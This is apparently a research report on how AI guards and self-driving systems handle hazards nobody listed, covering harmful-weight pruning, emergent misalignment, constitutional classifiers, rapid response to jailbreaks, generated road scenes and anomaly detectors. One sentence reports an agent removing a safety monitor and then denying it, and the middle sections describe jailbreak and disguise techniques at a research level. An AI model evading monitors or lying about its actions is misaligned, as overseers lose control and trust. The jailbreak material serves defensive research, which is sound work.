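score = weight × gradient of the loss

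The loss is low when the model assigns the harmful answer a high probability, and the gradient is the rate at which the loss rises as the weight increases. If a weight is 0.5 and its gradient is −0.2, its score is their product, −0.1, so setting the weight to zero would raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful answer less likely. Orgad and colleagues deleted the weights with the most strongly negative scores, except those that also mattered for harmless tasks.

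Deleting 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights sharply reduced harmful answers, even under strong jailbreaks. In a model with 8 billion weights, that is 40,000 to 80,000. The models kept most of their other abilities, though they followed instructions less well and refused more harmless requests.

To test transfer, the team chose which weights to delete using one category of harm and measured the effect on another, leaving out any prompts that belonged to both. For example, when testing on privacy violations, they did not use requests for malware that steals personal data to choose the weights. Deleting weights chosen from malware answers substantially reduced hate speech, instructions for physical harm and adult content. Most other pairs of categories gave similar results.

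This is good evidence that models produce different harms in partly the same way. It is weaker evidence about how they recognise harms, because the altered models could still identify harmful requests and explain the risks. The overlap in weights may also depend on safety training. The harmful weights were easier to separate from useful ones in safety-trained models, and deleting them also caused more refusals of harmless financial questions, a topic close to ones that models learn to refuse. A harm that safety training never covered might not use the same weights.

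A model's activations also indicate which kind of harm a request involves. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) describes a probe that distinguished ten categories of harm with an average AUROC of 0.937. Activations near the start of the network already gave 0.903, so much of this information probably comes directly from the words. A guard built on such activations could learn one general sign of harm or ten separate ones, and both might fit its training examples equally well, as with the two cues that always agree.

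### Narrow training with wide effects

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, could make it behave badly in unrelated situations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) measured a similar effect in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* by training two models on bad medical advice. One model had not yet been through reinforcement learning. The other had been through reinforcement learning that rewarded traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. The table shows how far each model's scores fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

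| Test | Fall without earlier reinforcement learning | Fall after rewards for good traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The untreated model lost as much on the general tests as on the medical ones, although the harmful training was only about medicine. Rewarding good traits seems to have confined most of the damage to medicine. However, the untreated model had received no reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have had some of the same effect.

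Orgad and colleagues found a small set of weights that may cause harmful behaviour to spread beyond the narrow subject a model is trained on. When they deleted these weights before the harmful training, the model still learned the narrow behaviour, but it spread less. In most cases, deleting weights chosen using one subject also reduced the spread from training on another.

If bad behaviour can spread from one subject to others, perhaps good behaviour can too. Jagadeesh and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement-learning data with health conversations in which the model was rewarded for the same good traits. It did better on 17 of 19 evaluations than a model given the same amount of ordinary training, and its average score across all 19 was 11.3 points higher. Some of the tests had nothing to do with health. On coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, its score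 for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Its score on general misalignment also improved, from 0.840 to 0.877, but that could have been chance.

Broader training, with conversations on many topics, improved results on 44 of 53 evaluations, including AgentHarm. When the team used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, none of the main tests improved significantly, so the gains came more from the rewards than from the topics. The average gain was 3.6 points on 16 evaluations built from real use, compared with 9.1 across all 53, so artificial tests may overstate the benefit to users.

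Some of the gain came with more refusals. The model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, up from 13.2%, and 2.7% of everyday requests, up from 1.5%. It still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations when the team counted only cases in which neither model refused.

These experiments rewarded general habits rather than refusal of one category of harm. Honesty about a diagnosis and honesty about a failed coding task are the same habit in two settings, so transfer between them is easy to understand. It would be harder to explain why learning to refuse malware requests should help a model recognise a copyright violation.

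Other broad lessons have had weaker effects in situations less like those in training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini. One trained on 230,000 fictional documents in which AIs chose good actions, another on documents in which they chose bad ones, and the third on neither. All three then trained on reasoning, mostly about mathematics and code, with no safety training.

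On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copy trained on good documents scored best and the copy trained on bad ones scored worst, as expected. On most chat tests, these two copies had similar scores, at least as high as those of the copy trained without any documents. On agent tests, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly. The documents may have worked less well than the health conversations because they were used before reinforcement learning, which could override their effect, whereas the health conversations were part of reinforcement learning.

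### Teaching reasons as well as examples

A list of examples often fits several rules, and a written explanation can influence which one a model learns. Researchers at Anthropic trained models on documents explaining different sets of values, then gave them identical examples of which cheeses to prefer. Each model then expressed preferences and political opinions that matched its own documents, in subjects the examples did not cover, such as art and transport. The documents worked less well without the cheese examples.

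Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) reports that training on situations close to a test reduced misbehaviour in that test but not on separate measures. This made the test less useful for detecting the problem that remained. Training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the values it wants the model to have) improved behaviour, even though this material looked nothing like the tests.

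Training on examples of good responses cut the failure rate on one blackmail test from 22% to 15%, according to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*. Adding ethical deliberation to the same responses cut it to 3%. Training on about 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of conversations in which Claude advised people facing ethical dilemmas worked as well as training on 85 million tokens that imitated the test.

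Including reasons in the training data does not always make the training carry over. The fictional documents in OpenAI's experiment also explained why the AI rejected the alternative, but they had little effect on the chat and agent tests. Later training may have weakened their effect, or reasons given for a fictional AI's choice may transfer less well than reasons the model was trained to give itself.

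Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2024, trains a model on the text of safety policies and teaches it to reason about them before answering. The model can then apply a policy's general wording to a request unlike any of its training examples. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in such models to the base model, the version before this training. Success in applying the policies wouldn't show how a model handles a harm that none of them covers, because it would then have to extend a policy's purpose beyond its wording.

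Some guard models receive a written policy along with each input, so an operator can respond to a new harm by adding a sentence to the policy, without retraining the guard. The guard still has to apply the policy correctly, and a small version of *UniGuard* with written safety policies scored only 67 to 75 on three benchmarks of agent logs and policies.

The operator must also notice when a harm is missing from the policy. *ProGuard* (2025) tested whether guards could help with this by removing half the categories from lists of harms and showing models unsafe content. The models had to decide whether the content fitted a remaining category and, if not, suggest a new one. A model trained for the task did much better than the others, but most struggled to recognise harms that were not on the list. A guard that puts a new harm in an existing category may still block it, but the operator's records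 would then hide the new harm, as stock descriptions do in California's disengagement reports.

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty, human agency and care. The company explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Under the Spec, a model may point out consequences that a user has overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as the user's decision.

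Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The five values often conflict, and a model could endorse all of them and still give priority to the wrong one when a new harm appears.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new rulebook. A week before the update, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. To find out whether the values help with unlisted harms, OpenAI could train one copy of a model on specific rules and another on the same rules plus the reasons for them, then test both on harms the rules don't mention.

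## Does enlarging the list, or learning fast from the first case, work better?

Developers can rely less on transfer by adding hazards to the list the system is trained on. They can generate examples of a hazard before anyone meets it, or wait for the first real case and fix the system before the second. So far, generated examples have helped most as variations on hazards that somebody had already recorded or thought of. Learning from the first case works best when a hazard recurs often and its first appearance does little damage, which describes many jailbreaks better than rare road hazards.

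### Generating rare road scenes

A driving world model generates video of how a scene would develop, given what the car does. In February, Waymo (2026) announced one built on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose model for generating interactive 3D scenes. Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied collection of videos, and Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data (laser measurements of distance) as well as camera images. Engineers can use the resulting model to simulate situations that Waymo's own cars have never recorded.

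Engineers can control the simulation by changing what Waymo's car does, rearranging the road and the other traffic, or describing a scene in words. Waymo's published examples include a tornado, an elephant, a vehicle with furniture balanced precariously on top, and a flooded cul-de-sac. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam video into what Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

Waymo gives no figures on whether these scenes make its cars safer. One of its cars drove into flood water in April, two months after the announcement, but Waymo may not have trained that car on generated floods. Training also requires more than a realistic picture of a flood. Someone must decide what the car should do there, and the simulation must get the consequences right, such as deep water disabling the car.

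### From generated scenes to safer driving

Other teams have measured the effect of generated scenes, mostly in simulation. In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) turned ordinary recordings into near-collisions. They built an editable 3D model of each recorded street and moved one of its vehicles onto a collision course. A path-finding program then calculated how the self-driving car could brake or swerve in time, and this path became the training target. From 53 recorded scenes they made 188 scenarios that passed their quality checks, and used 100 for training.

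On a separate simulated benchmark, this training cut the collision rate of one driving system, SparseDrive, from 52.7% to 28.2%. Another system, UniAD, improved only from 66.7% to 65.2%, although its planned paths in unseen generated scenes had become much better. SparseDrive chooses from a set of template paths, and the team had added nine evasive templates to the original 18, so it gained new manoeuvres as well as new examples. SparseDrive's simulated driving got worse after the second of five rounds of training, and the team reported the second round, which may make the result look better than it would on a fresh test.

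The most useful scenes may differ from one system to another. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026), researchers generated scenes to exploit the weaknesses of particular driving systems, and each system improved most on scenes made against itself. The survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) warns that steering a generator towards danger can produce implausible scenes, so better results on them may not mean lower real risk. It adds that the field has no standard way to measure how well generated scenes cover rare events.

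*OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from real rare events instead. Many dashcam videos show such events only from the front, but self-driving systems usually need views from several cameras, so the team used a model to generate the missing side and rear views. They then trained a driving system on the resulting videos and tested it in simulated rare events, such as roadworks and encounters with uncommon vehicles.

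| Extra training data | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| None | 58.8% |
| 10,000 randomly chosen drives | 11.1% |
| The same drives, plus rare events with real views from every camera | 0% |
| The same drives, plus rare events with generated side and rear views | 0% |

Generated views worked as well as real ones, but most of the improvement came from the randomly chosen drives. Judging by the percentages, there seem to have been only about 18 test runs, so 11.1% probably means two collisions.

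### New types or variations?

None of these experiments shows a generator producing a type of hazard that nobody had already thought of. Theocharous's team generated three types of scenario, all involving a vehicle in the car's path. Liu's team took its rare events from real roads. Waymo's elephant would be new to a predictor trained only on recordings from Waymo's fleet. But Genie 3 had probably been trained on many videos of elephants, and an engineer had to ask for one.

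A generator can also leave out dangers that are missing from its training data. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested this on 100 real crashes. Two existing world models were given the image from half a second before impact and the filming car's actual path, and generated what happened next. One produced a collision in only 9% of cases and the other in 12%. In the rest, the filming car often slowed or left its path, or the other vehicle kept pace with it or vanished. The models had learned from recordings in which dangerous moments almost always ended safely.

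The team trained a new model on ordinary driving and 6,194 clips of real crashes. It generated a collision in 86% of the same test cases. It also generated one in 8% of safe clips from the same video collection, compared with 2% for each of the older models. The researchers then used the new model to choose between driving on and braking, using recordings from a van approaching a pedestrian dummy. Once the dummy had started to cross, the new model's predictions led to braking at all 30 test moments, compared with nine for one older model. Before the dummy moved, the new model's predictions led to unnecessary braking at three of 30 moments, compared with none for the older model.

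The van's recordings came from a new source, but the hazard they showed, a crossing pedestrian, was familiar. The new model did better because it had trained on real crashes, which someone had to record first.

Generated scenes also don't help estimate what is missing from a list, because applying the Good–Turing formula to them would measure the variety of the generator's output rather than the variety of real road scenes.

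### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has used generated examples to train filters for a chatbot. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, wanted to block universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a dangerous subject, such as chemical or biological weapons. They trained the filters in four steps:

1. People write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content in plain language. For chemical weapons, it permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids helping someone acquire restricted chemicals.
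2. A language model trained to be helpful, but not to refuse, generates requests and answers for the categories on both lists.
3. Software varies these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and adding known jailbreak techniques. A language model also generates new attacks from descriptions of old ones.
4. The team trains one classifier to screen prompts and another to screen replies, adding ordinary harmless text to reduce false alarms. The second classifier updates its score as the chatbot writes, and stops the reply if the score gets too high.

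Anthropic offered testers up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten of its test questions. Nobody found one in an estimated 3,000 hours or more, but the prototype safeguard they were testing refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A revised version, which covered only chemical weapons, was far more practical and blocked over 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the chatbot alone.

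Those attempts used disguises that the team had kept out of the variations in step 3, and some were entirely new. Training on more kinds of variation also generally improved detection. This is good evidence that a wide range of generated disguises helps a filter recognise new ones. But the forbidden subject was the same in training and testing. To cover a new harm, someone has to think of it, add it to the constitution and repeat the process.

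Even a danger on the list can get through. The 2025 team had trained the prompt filter to block attempts to disguise a harmful reply so that it looked harmless on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that some attempts still worked because the filters checked prompts and replies separately. The new system checks each reply together with its prompt. To save computing, a probe on the chatbot's own activations screens everything and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system then uses a weighted combination of the two scores to decide whether to block the reply.

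| | 2025 prototype | 2025 revised version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic refused | About 44% | 0.38 percentage points more than without filters | 0.05% |
| Extra computing | Not given | 23.7% | About 3.5% of what the older two-filter design adds |
| Main test | Over 3,000 hours of human attacks | Automated attacks | About 1,700 hours of human attacks |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Over 95% blocked | No universal jailbreak, one serious weakness |

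That weakness was the only one testers found in about 198,000 attempts. They had found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the older design. At that rate they would have found three or four in 198,000, so part of the improvement could be luck. Experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### Learning from one example

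*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed accepting that some jailbreaks will succeed and focusing on blocking each new kind quickly. In their best method, a language model summarises the strategy behind a successful jailbreak and writes imitations of it aimed at other harmful requests. They then retrain a guard model on about 1,000 imitations per strategy and on harmless prompts.

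They tested this on six strategies, using one example of each. The success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for further attacks of the same kind and more than 15 for altered versions. The guard refused only slightly more harmless prompts. Much of the improvement came from the imitations. When the team retrained the guard on the original examples alone, 12% of all these attacks succeeded, compared with about 1.3% with the full set of imitations.

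Rapid response therefore still needs some transfer, but only from one attack to close variants of it. A method that needs less computation, in which a language model wrote text patterns to match each attack, also did well on attacks of the same kind, but its performance dropped much more on altered versions. The models in these experiments are now old, and Peng and colleagues note that attackers who understood the method might find ways around it.

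### Retraining as attacks change

In *Rapid Response*, the operator already knows which prompts were attacks. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when nobody labels the prompts. Their dataset contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

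The team then retrained the detector every week, using its own classifications of that week's prompts as labels. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, this cut the overall miss rate from about 4% to 0.3%, as low as when people labelled every prompt. But the method needs a good initial detector. With only one week of human labels and a false alarm rate of 0.3%, the self-trained detector missed 2.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% when people kept labelling the prompts.

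Self-training works only if attacks change slowly enough for the current detector to label most of them correctly. The dataset met this condition partly because of how the team built it. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from 76 templates, which the team combined with different harmful requests and sampled according to their popularity on a jailbreak-sharing website.

For more abrupt changes, Piet and colleagues designed a monitor that detects jailbreaks by their effect instead of their wording. When a chatbot gives a harmful reply, the monitor separates the disguise in the prompt from the harmful request. It then applies the disguise to ten other harmful requests, each for a different kind of harm, and sends them to a test model. If the replies contain at least five kinds of harm, the monitor labels the disguise a jailbreak.

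The team tried both systems on two families of computer-generated attacks that were not in the dataset. Among the attacks that produced harmful replies, the retrained detector caught 10% of one family and 14% of the other, while the monitor caught 51% and 79%. The monitor does better because it tests for what all universal jailbreaks have in common. However, it starts only after an attack has worked, so it can detect the first case but can't prevent it.

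### Finding the cause of a disengagement

A self-driving car can also learn from a single failure, but only if the training starts from the right moment. By the time a safety driver takes over, the mistake has usually happened. In *DRARL*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) look for the cause in the behaviour of other road users. They train a model on how road users moved while the driving system was learning, then use it to generate 1,000 possible positions for each road user one second ahead. If the actual position has a probability below 0.01%, they count the behaviour as unfamiliar. They treat the first such moment in the recording as the start of the cause.

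They then build simulations around that moment. Some repeat the unfamiliar behaviour and others vary it, so the system doesn't just memorise one recording. The tests recreated robotaxi disengagements from Beijing and Guangzhou in a simulator, and the system trained on fewer than 5% of the cases of each type.

| How the system trained | Person rushing across the road: collided / passed | Overtaking car cutting in: collided / passed |
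|---|---|---|
| Replaying the recordings | 45% / 55% | 42% / 58% |
| Simulations starting from a random moment | 12% / 49% | 35% / 50% |
| Simulations starting from the identified cause | 0% / 82% | 6% / 81% |

The car got stuck in the remaining runs. This happened in 18% and 13% of runs with the full method and never when the system trained on replays. Some of the added safety therefore came from excessive caution. Starting from the disengagement itself brought almost no improvement.

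The method deliberately doesn't learn from failures in which the car's sensors or recognition software missed an obstacle. In tests, it correctly set aside 94.7% of frames involving rubbish on the road. It would probably do the same with a fallen mattress that the car failed to detect, and engineers would have to fix the problem by other means.

Once a real case has revealed a new type of hazard, generated examples of it can help. *M4World* (2026) describes a simulator that its developers adapted using a few clips of a truck carrying trees. Training an object detector on the simulator's synthetic clips substantially improved its detection of such trucks without making it worse at detecting ordinary objects. Similarly, ten examples of a new kind of event were enough to reduce errors in predicting how risky viewers found it.

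### When the first case is enough

Learning fast is a sufficient defence only if the first case is survivable, noticed and reported.

Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response may be inadequate when a single harmful reply could cause serious damage. Rapid response suits misuse that takes many exchanges, because the operator has time to step in. A flooded underpass can kill the first passenger, so the lesson has to come from something other than the first case.

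To learn from the first case, a person or a monitor has to notice the failure. Piet's monitor can detect jailbreaks that produce obviously harmful replies, but a near miss with a strange hazard on the road may go unnoticed.

Learning from the first case requires someone to report it to people who can change the system. Peng and colleagues recommend paying outsiders to disclose jailbreaks, but an attacker with a private method has no reason to disclose it.

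Even then, the fix has to work. Waymo's cars kept entering closed freeway lanes after a recall meant to prevent this. The fix also has to arrive before most of the repeats. Suppose people use a newly posted jailbreak 100 times a day for ten days. Blocking it after one day prevents 900 of the 1,000 uses, while blocking it after a week prevents 300. Speed would matter far less in Koopman's heavy-tailed example, where each kind of surprise hardly ever recurs.

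## Can anomaly detection catch what a harm predictor misses?

An anomaly detector learns what normal data look like and flags whatever departs from them. It can therefore catch some unusual hazards that nobody listed and that a harm predictor misses, such as a mattress on the road. But it misses dangers that look ordinary and raises false alarms for harmless things that look strange. The best detectors now do well on the main road benchmarks, although many of them used examples of other strange objects.

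### Scoring how unusual an input is

Developers choose a score that should be low for normal inputs and high for everything else. They then set the threshold using normal inputs kept out of training, as with the jailbreak detectors described earlier. Neither step requires an example of an anomaly.

Two common scores come from an ordinary classifier. Suppose a network sorts road objects into cars, people and signs. For each class it computes a number z, called a logit, which is higher when the object fits the class better. The scores are:

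confidence score = 1 − (largest e^z ÷ sum of all e^z)

energy score = −log(sum of all e^z)

The fraction in the first formula is the probability the network assigns to its top-ranked class. The table applies both formulas to invented logits.

| Object | Logits (car, person, sign) | Confidence score | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car | 5, 1, 0 | 0.02 | −5.0 |
| Person leaning on a car | 4, 4, 0 | 0.50 | −4.7 |
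| Mattress | 1, −3, −4 | 0.02 | −1.0 |

The mattress fits every class badly, but it fits "car" much better than the others. Each of its logits is 4 lower than the ordinary car's, so the two objects get the same class probabilities and the same confidence score. That score ranks the person leaning on the car as the strangest object, though the person is only hard to classify. The energy score correctly ranks the mattress as the strangest because it also reflects how well an object fits any class. But it would also fail if the mattress produced a high logit for "car".

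The Mahalanobis distance uses the network's internal features instead of its final answer. Developers record the average and spread of each feature for each class, then measure how far a new input is from the nearest class. If the features vary independently, the formula is:

squared distance = sum over features of ((value − class average) ÷ standard deviation)²

A feature 4 units from its average adds 16 to the total if its standard deviation is 1, but a feature 20 units away adds only 1 if its standard deviation is 20, because it often varies by that much.

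The other two scores, reconstruction error and likelihood, don't require classes. Reconstruction error works for images as it did in one of the jailbreak detectors. The worse a network rebuilds an input, the more unusual the input is considered. For the likelihood score, a generative model learns how probable different images are, and an improbable image counts as unusual.

### Unusual but harmless, familiar but dangerous

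All five scores try to measure unfamiliarity rather than danger, so they give the right answer in only two of these four cases.

| | Harmless | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Parked cars: no alarm, correctly | A child stepping out between parked cars: missed |
| Unusual | A street parade on a side road: false alarm | A mattress in the lane: caught |

A harm predictor trained on pedestrian accidents would probably catch the child, so a car that runs both systems can cover three of the four cells. Neither system helps with a danger that looks familiar but was missing from the harm predictor's training. A flooded underpass, for example, may look like any wet road. Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes marked with ordinary cones, and an anomaly detector might well have flagged nothing there.

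Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, try to detect familiar objects that are hazardous because of where they are, such as a traffic cone in the lane rather than at the roadside. They argue that existing detectors miss these hazards because they look for unusual textures. They cut familiar objects out of the background of street photographs, pasted them onto the road, and trained a detector on more than 6,000 of the resulting images. The detector may still miss a child between parked cars, who is in a normal place until a moment before the danger.

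### When strange images look more likely than normal ones

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that likelihood can be badly wrong, even though it seems the most principled of the five scores because it directly estimates how probable an input is. They trained a generative model on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on photographs of house numbers. They measured likelihood by the average number of bits needed to encode each colour value, where fewer bits mean a more likely image.

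A model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles needed 3.46 bits per value to encode new photographs of the same kind, but only 2.39 to encode house numbers. Each image has 3,072 values, so a house number took about 3,300 fewer bits. Two other types of generative model also wrongly assigned house numbers a higher likelihood, but a model trained on house numbers did not assign a higher likelihood to animals and vehicles.

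Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect partly to the variance of the pixel values. A biased coin shows more simply how something atypical can be highly likely. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence with 60 heads. Anyone who saw 100 heads would still suspect a different coin, because nearly all sequences from this coin contain roughly 60 heads.

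An anomaly detector could flag inputs whose likelihood is unusually high as well as unusually low. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) describes such a test for small batches of images. When a model had trained on faces, however, photographs of animals and vehicles had likelihoods so close to the expected value that the test could not reject them without also rejecting new faces.

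Improving the generative model doesn't reliably help either. When Li and colleagues deliberately made a simple model of image features fit the normal data less well, it detected anomalies better. They explain that the right quantity is the input's probability among anomalies divided by its probability among normal data. A model of normal data supplies only the denominator.

### What normal data alone can't teach

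The missing half of the ratio also limits what any algorithm can achieve. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends a 2022 paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied detectors that learn only from normal data. They call detection learnable if some algorithm approaches the best possible performance as it receives more normal examples, whatever the anomalies are within the range considered.

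They proved that detection is not learnable if normal and anomalous inputs can follow any distributions, because the two may overlap. As in the earlier proof with two worlds, two cases can then have identical training data but opposite correct answers. If a harmless puddle and a deep flood can produce the same image, the best response depends on which is more common, and a detector can't learn that from normal images alone.

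Ruling out overlap between normal inputs and anomalies isn't always enough to make detection learnable. For detectors built from a standard kind of neural network, Fang and colleagues showed that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that this offers little practical reassurance. The results are better under narrower assumptions, for example when anomalies differ clearly from normal images in both content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that developers should not expect one detector to work everywhere.

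Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that the theory is more encouraging if there is a gap between normal and anomalous inputs. If every anomaly is more than a known distance from every normal input, a detector can accept anything within that distance of a training example and flag the rest. This rule never misses an anomaly, and it raises fewer false alarms as the training examples cover more of the normal region. If the normal region has a known maximum size, developers can also calculate in advance how many examples they need.

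They also proved that without a gap or a comparable assumption, detection can remain impossible even when normal and anomalous inputs never overlap. Whether a gap exists depends on what the system measures. Puddles and floods differ greatly in water depth but may have very similar features in a network that learned to recognise cars and pedestrians.

### Features that nobody needed

Li and colleagues argue that detectors built on classifiers have a basic flaw, because a classifier learns only the features that separate its own classes. They trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network had not needed to learn how dogs differ from cats during training, so it represented them similarly.

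Scores based on confidence have a different weakness, since a network can give a wrong answer with high confidence. The team tested 14 image classifiers with thresholds set to accept 95% of ordinary images. Confidence, energy and two similar scores also accepted, on average, more than 60% of anomalous images.

To find out how much of the problem lay in the features, the team trained a separate classifier on both normal and anomalous examples. Even this classifier couldn't fully separate them, so no score based on the same features could either. Larger models with broader training did better, but progress was slow. On a difficult set of anomalies, the largest model tested still had an error of over 5% from inadequate features alone. Other features were useful but obscured by irrelevant ones. Selecting the useful ones raised AUROC by over 10 points on average, but this required examples of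 the anomalies, and the best features for one kind of anomaly made detection of other kinds worse.

Some poor results come from benchmark errors. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that one benchmark's anomalies included a class from the training data. Correcting this raised AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The correction doesn't refute the argument about missing features, which the paper's own measurements support.

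A safety monitor benefits from detecting both inputs unlike its training data and inputs that are ambiguous to the model. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) compared detectors on recordings of brain activity. Only generative methods protected the system by flagging recordings that were unlike the training data. Classifier-based methods also prevented mistakes, but they did so by flagging ambiguous recordings, including ordinary ones. The result suggests that the failure of generative models on photographs doesn't carry over to every kind of data.

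### How well road-anomaly detectors do now

In road benchmarks, a detector scores every pixel in a street photograph. SegmentMeIfYouCan has two parts, with only 100 and 327 test images. *SAFe* (2026) describes the first as covering larger anomalies anywhere in the scene and the second as covering small obstacles on the road. Fishyscapes also has two parts. Lost and Found contains real lost objects on the road, and Static contains objects pasted into street scenes.

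The table gives two measures for each benchmark. The first, average precision (AP), is the share of flagged pixels that are truly anomalous, averaged over different thresholds. The second is the share of normal pixels flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of anomalous ones. The scores for the two older methods come from Gao, Li and colleagues, whose own detector appears below, and the rest come from Mu and colleagues.

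| Detector | Large anomalies | Small obstacles | Lost and Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier confidence | 28.0%, 72.1% | 15.7%, 16.6% | Not given |
| Mahalanobis distance | 20.0%, 87.0% | 20.9%, 13.1% | Not given |
| UNO (2024) | 96.3%, 2.0% | 93.2%, 0.2% | 74.8%, 2.7% |
| PixOOD (2026) | 68.9%, 54.3% | 88.9%, 0.3% | 93.6%, 0.5% |
| LARAD (2026) | 96.6%, 2.5% | 90.6%, 0.07% | 77.8%, 11.6% |

Newer detectors do far better than the simplest anomaly scores, but their ranking changes from one benchmark to the next, as one would expect if no detector works everywhere. PixOOD is easily the best of these detectors on Lost and Found, yet to catch 95% of the large anomalies it must flag more than half of all normal pixels. LARAD does very well on large anomalies but less well on Lost and Found. Mu and colleagues attribute this to its reliance on an object's surroundings, which makes it less sensitive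 to tiny isolated objects.

In some respects, these figures overstate how well the detectors work. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) notes that standard evaluations ignore pixels outside the road and pavement, so false alarms in trees or buildings don't count. Because the scores count pixels, a detector could also miss a small object entirely and still catch 95% of the anomalous pixels if the other objects were large.

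Real anomalies are also very rare. *ReinSeg* (2026) uses a benchmark of laser scans in which only 87,499 of almost 194 million points belong to anomalies, or about 1 in 2,200. If a detector caught every anomalous point but also flagged 1% of normal points, about 96% of the points it flagged would be normal. Its AUROC would still be at least 0.99, which is why researchers in this field prefer average precision.

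Some detectors have also trained on anomalies similar to those in the test. On Fishyscapes Static, the leading methods trained on images with pasted objects, and the test objects are also pasted. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes their lead to this similarity. A detector could do well there through the shortcut of recognising signs of pasting.

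The same paper describes a detector that needs no extra training and uses CLIP, the model that matches pictures to text. It reached an AP of 92.8% on large anomalies. On Lost and Found it reached 75.0%, but only with text prompts for anomalous objects, so it again relied on something like a list of what to look for. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports a similar benefit from combining images and text, which raised AP on Lost and Found from 46.0% to 69.5%.

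Other tests measure whether a detector can identify changes that affect a whole driving image, such as different weather or an attacker's alterations. Distance-based scores are the most reliable on these tests, closely followed by methods that estimate probability density, while reconstruction error is less consistent. But a car that treated every change of weather as an anomaly would not be very useful.

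### Tolerating new weather while flagging new objects

A driving system should cope with known objects in new conditions (a new source, in this report's terms) and still flag objects of an unknown kind (a new type). Both look different from the training data, and training for either goal tends to interfere with the other.

*Generalize or Detect?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024) measured the conflict on 200 images of streets in fog, rain, snow or darkness, into which an image generator had inserted strange objects. The second column of the table shows how closely the regions a network labelled as cars, roads and so on overlapped with the true ones.

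| What the network trained for | Overlap for known objects | AP for strange objects | Normal pixels flagged when catching 95% of strange ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard labelling | 46.9% | 3.9% | 55.5% |
| Tolerating changes in colour and sharpness | 48.6% | 2.1% | 72.8% |
| Flagging strange objects | 45.6% | 20.7% | 14.4% |
| Both, using generated scenes | 54.1% | 82.4% | 1.0% |

Training for tolerance improved the labelling of known objects but made strange ones harder to detect. Training to flag strange objects had the opposite effect. Detectors trained this way can also flag a car in an unusual colour or a pedestrian in unfamiliar clothes.

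The last row is the team's own method. An image generator redraws each training street in different weather or a different place and adds a strange object. The detector learns to score the strange object higher than known ones, while scoring known objects about the same in the original and redrawn scenes. Because it trains on both changes, it can learn to treat a strange object differently from new weather or a new place.

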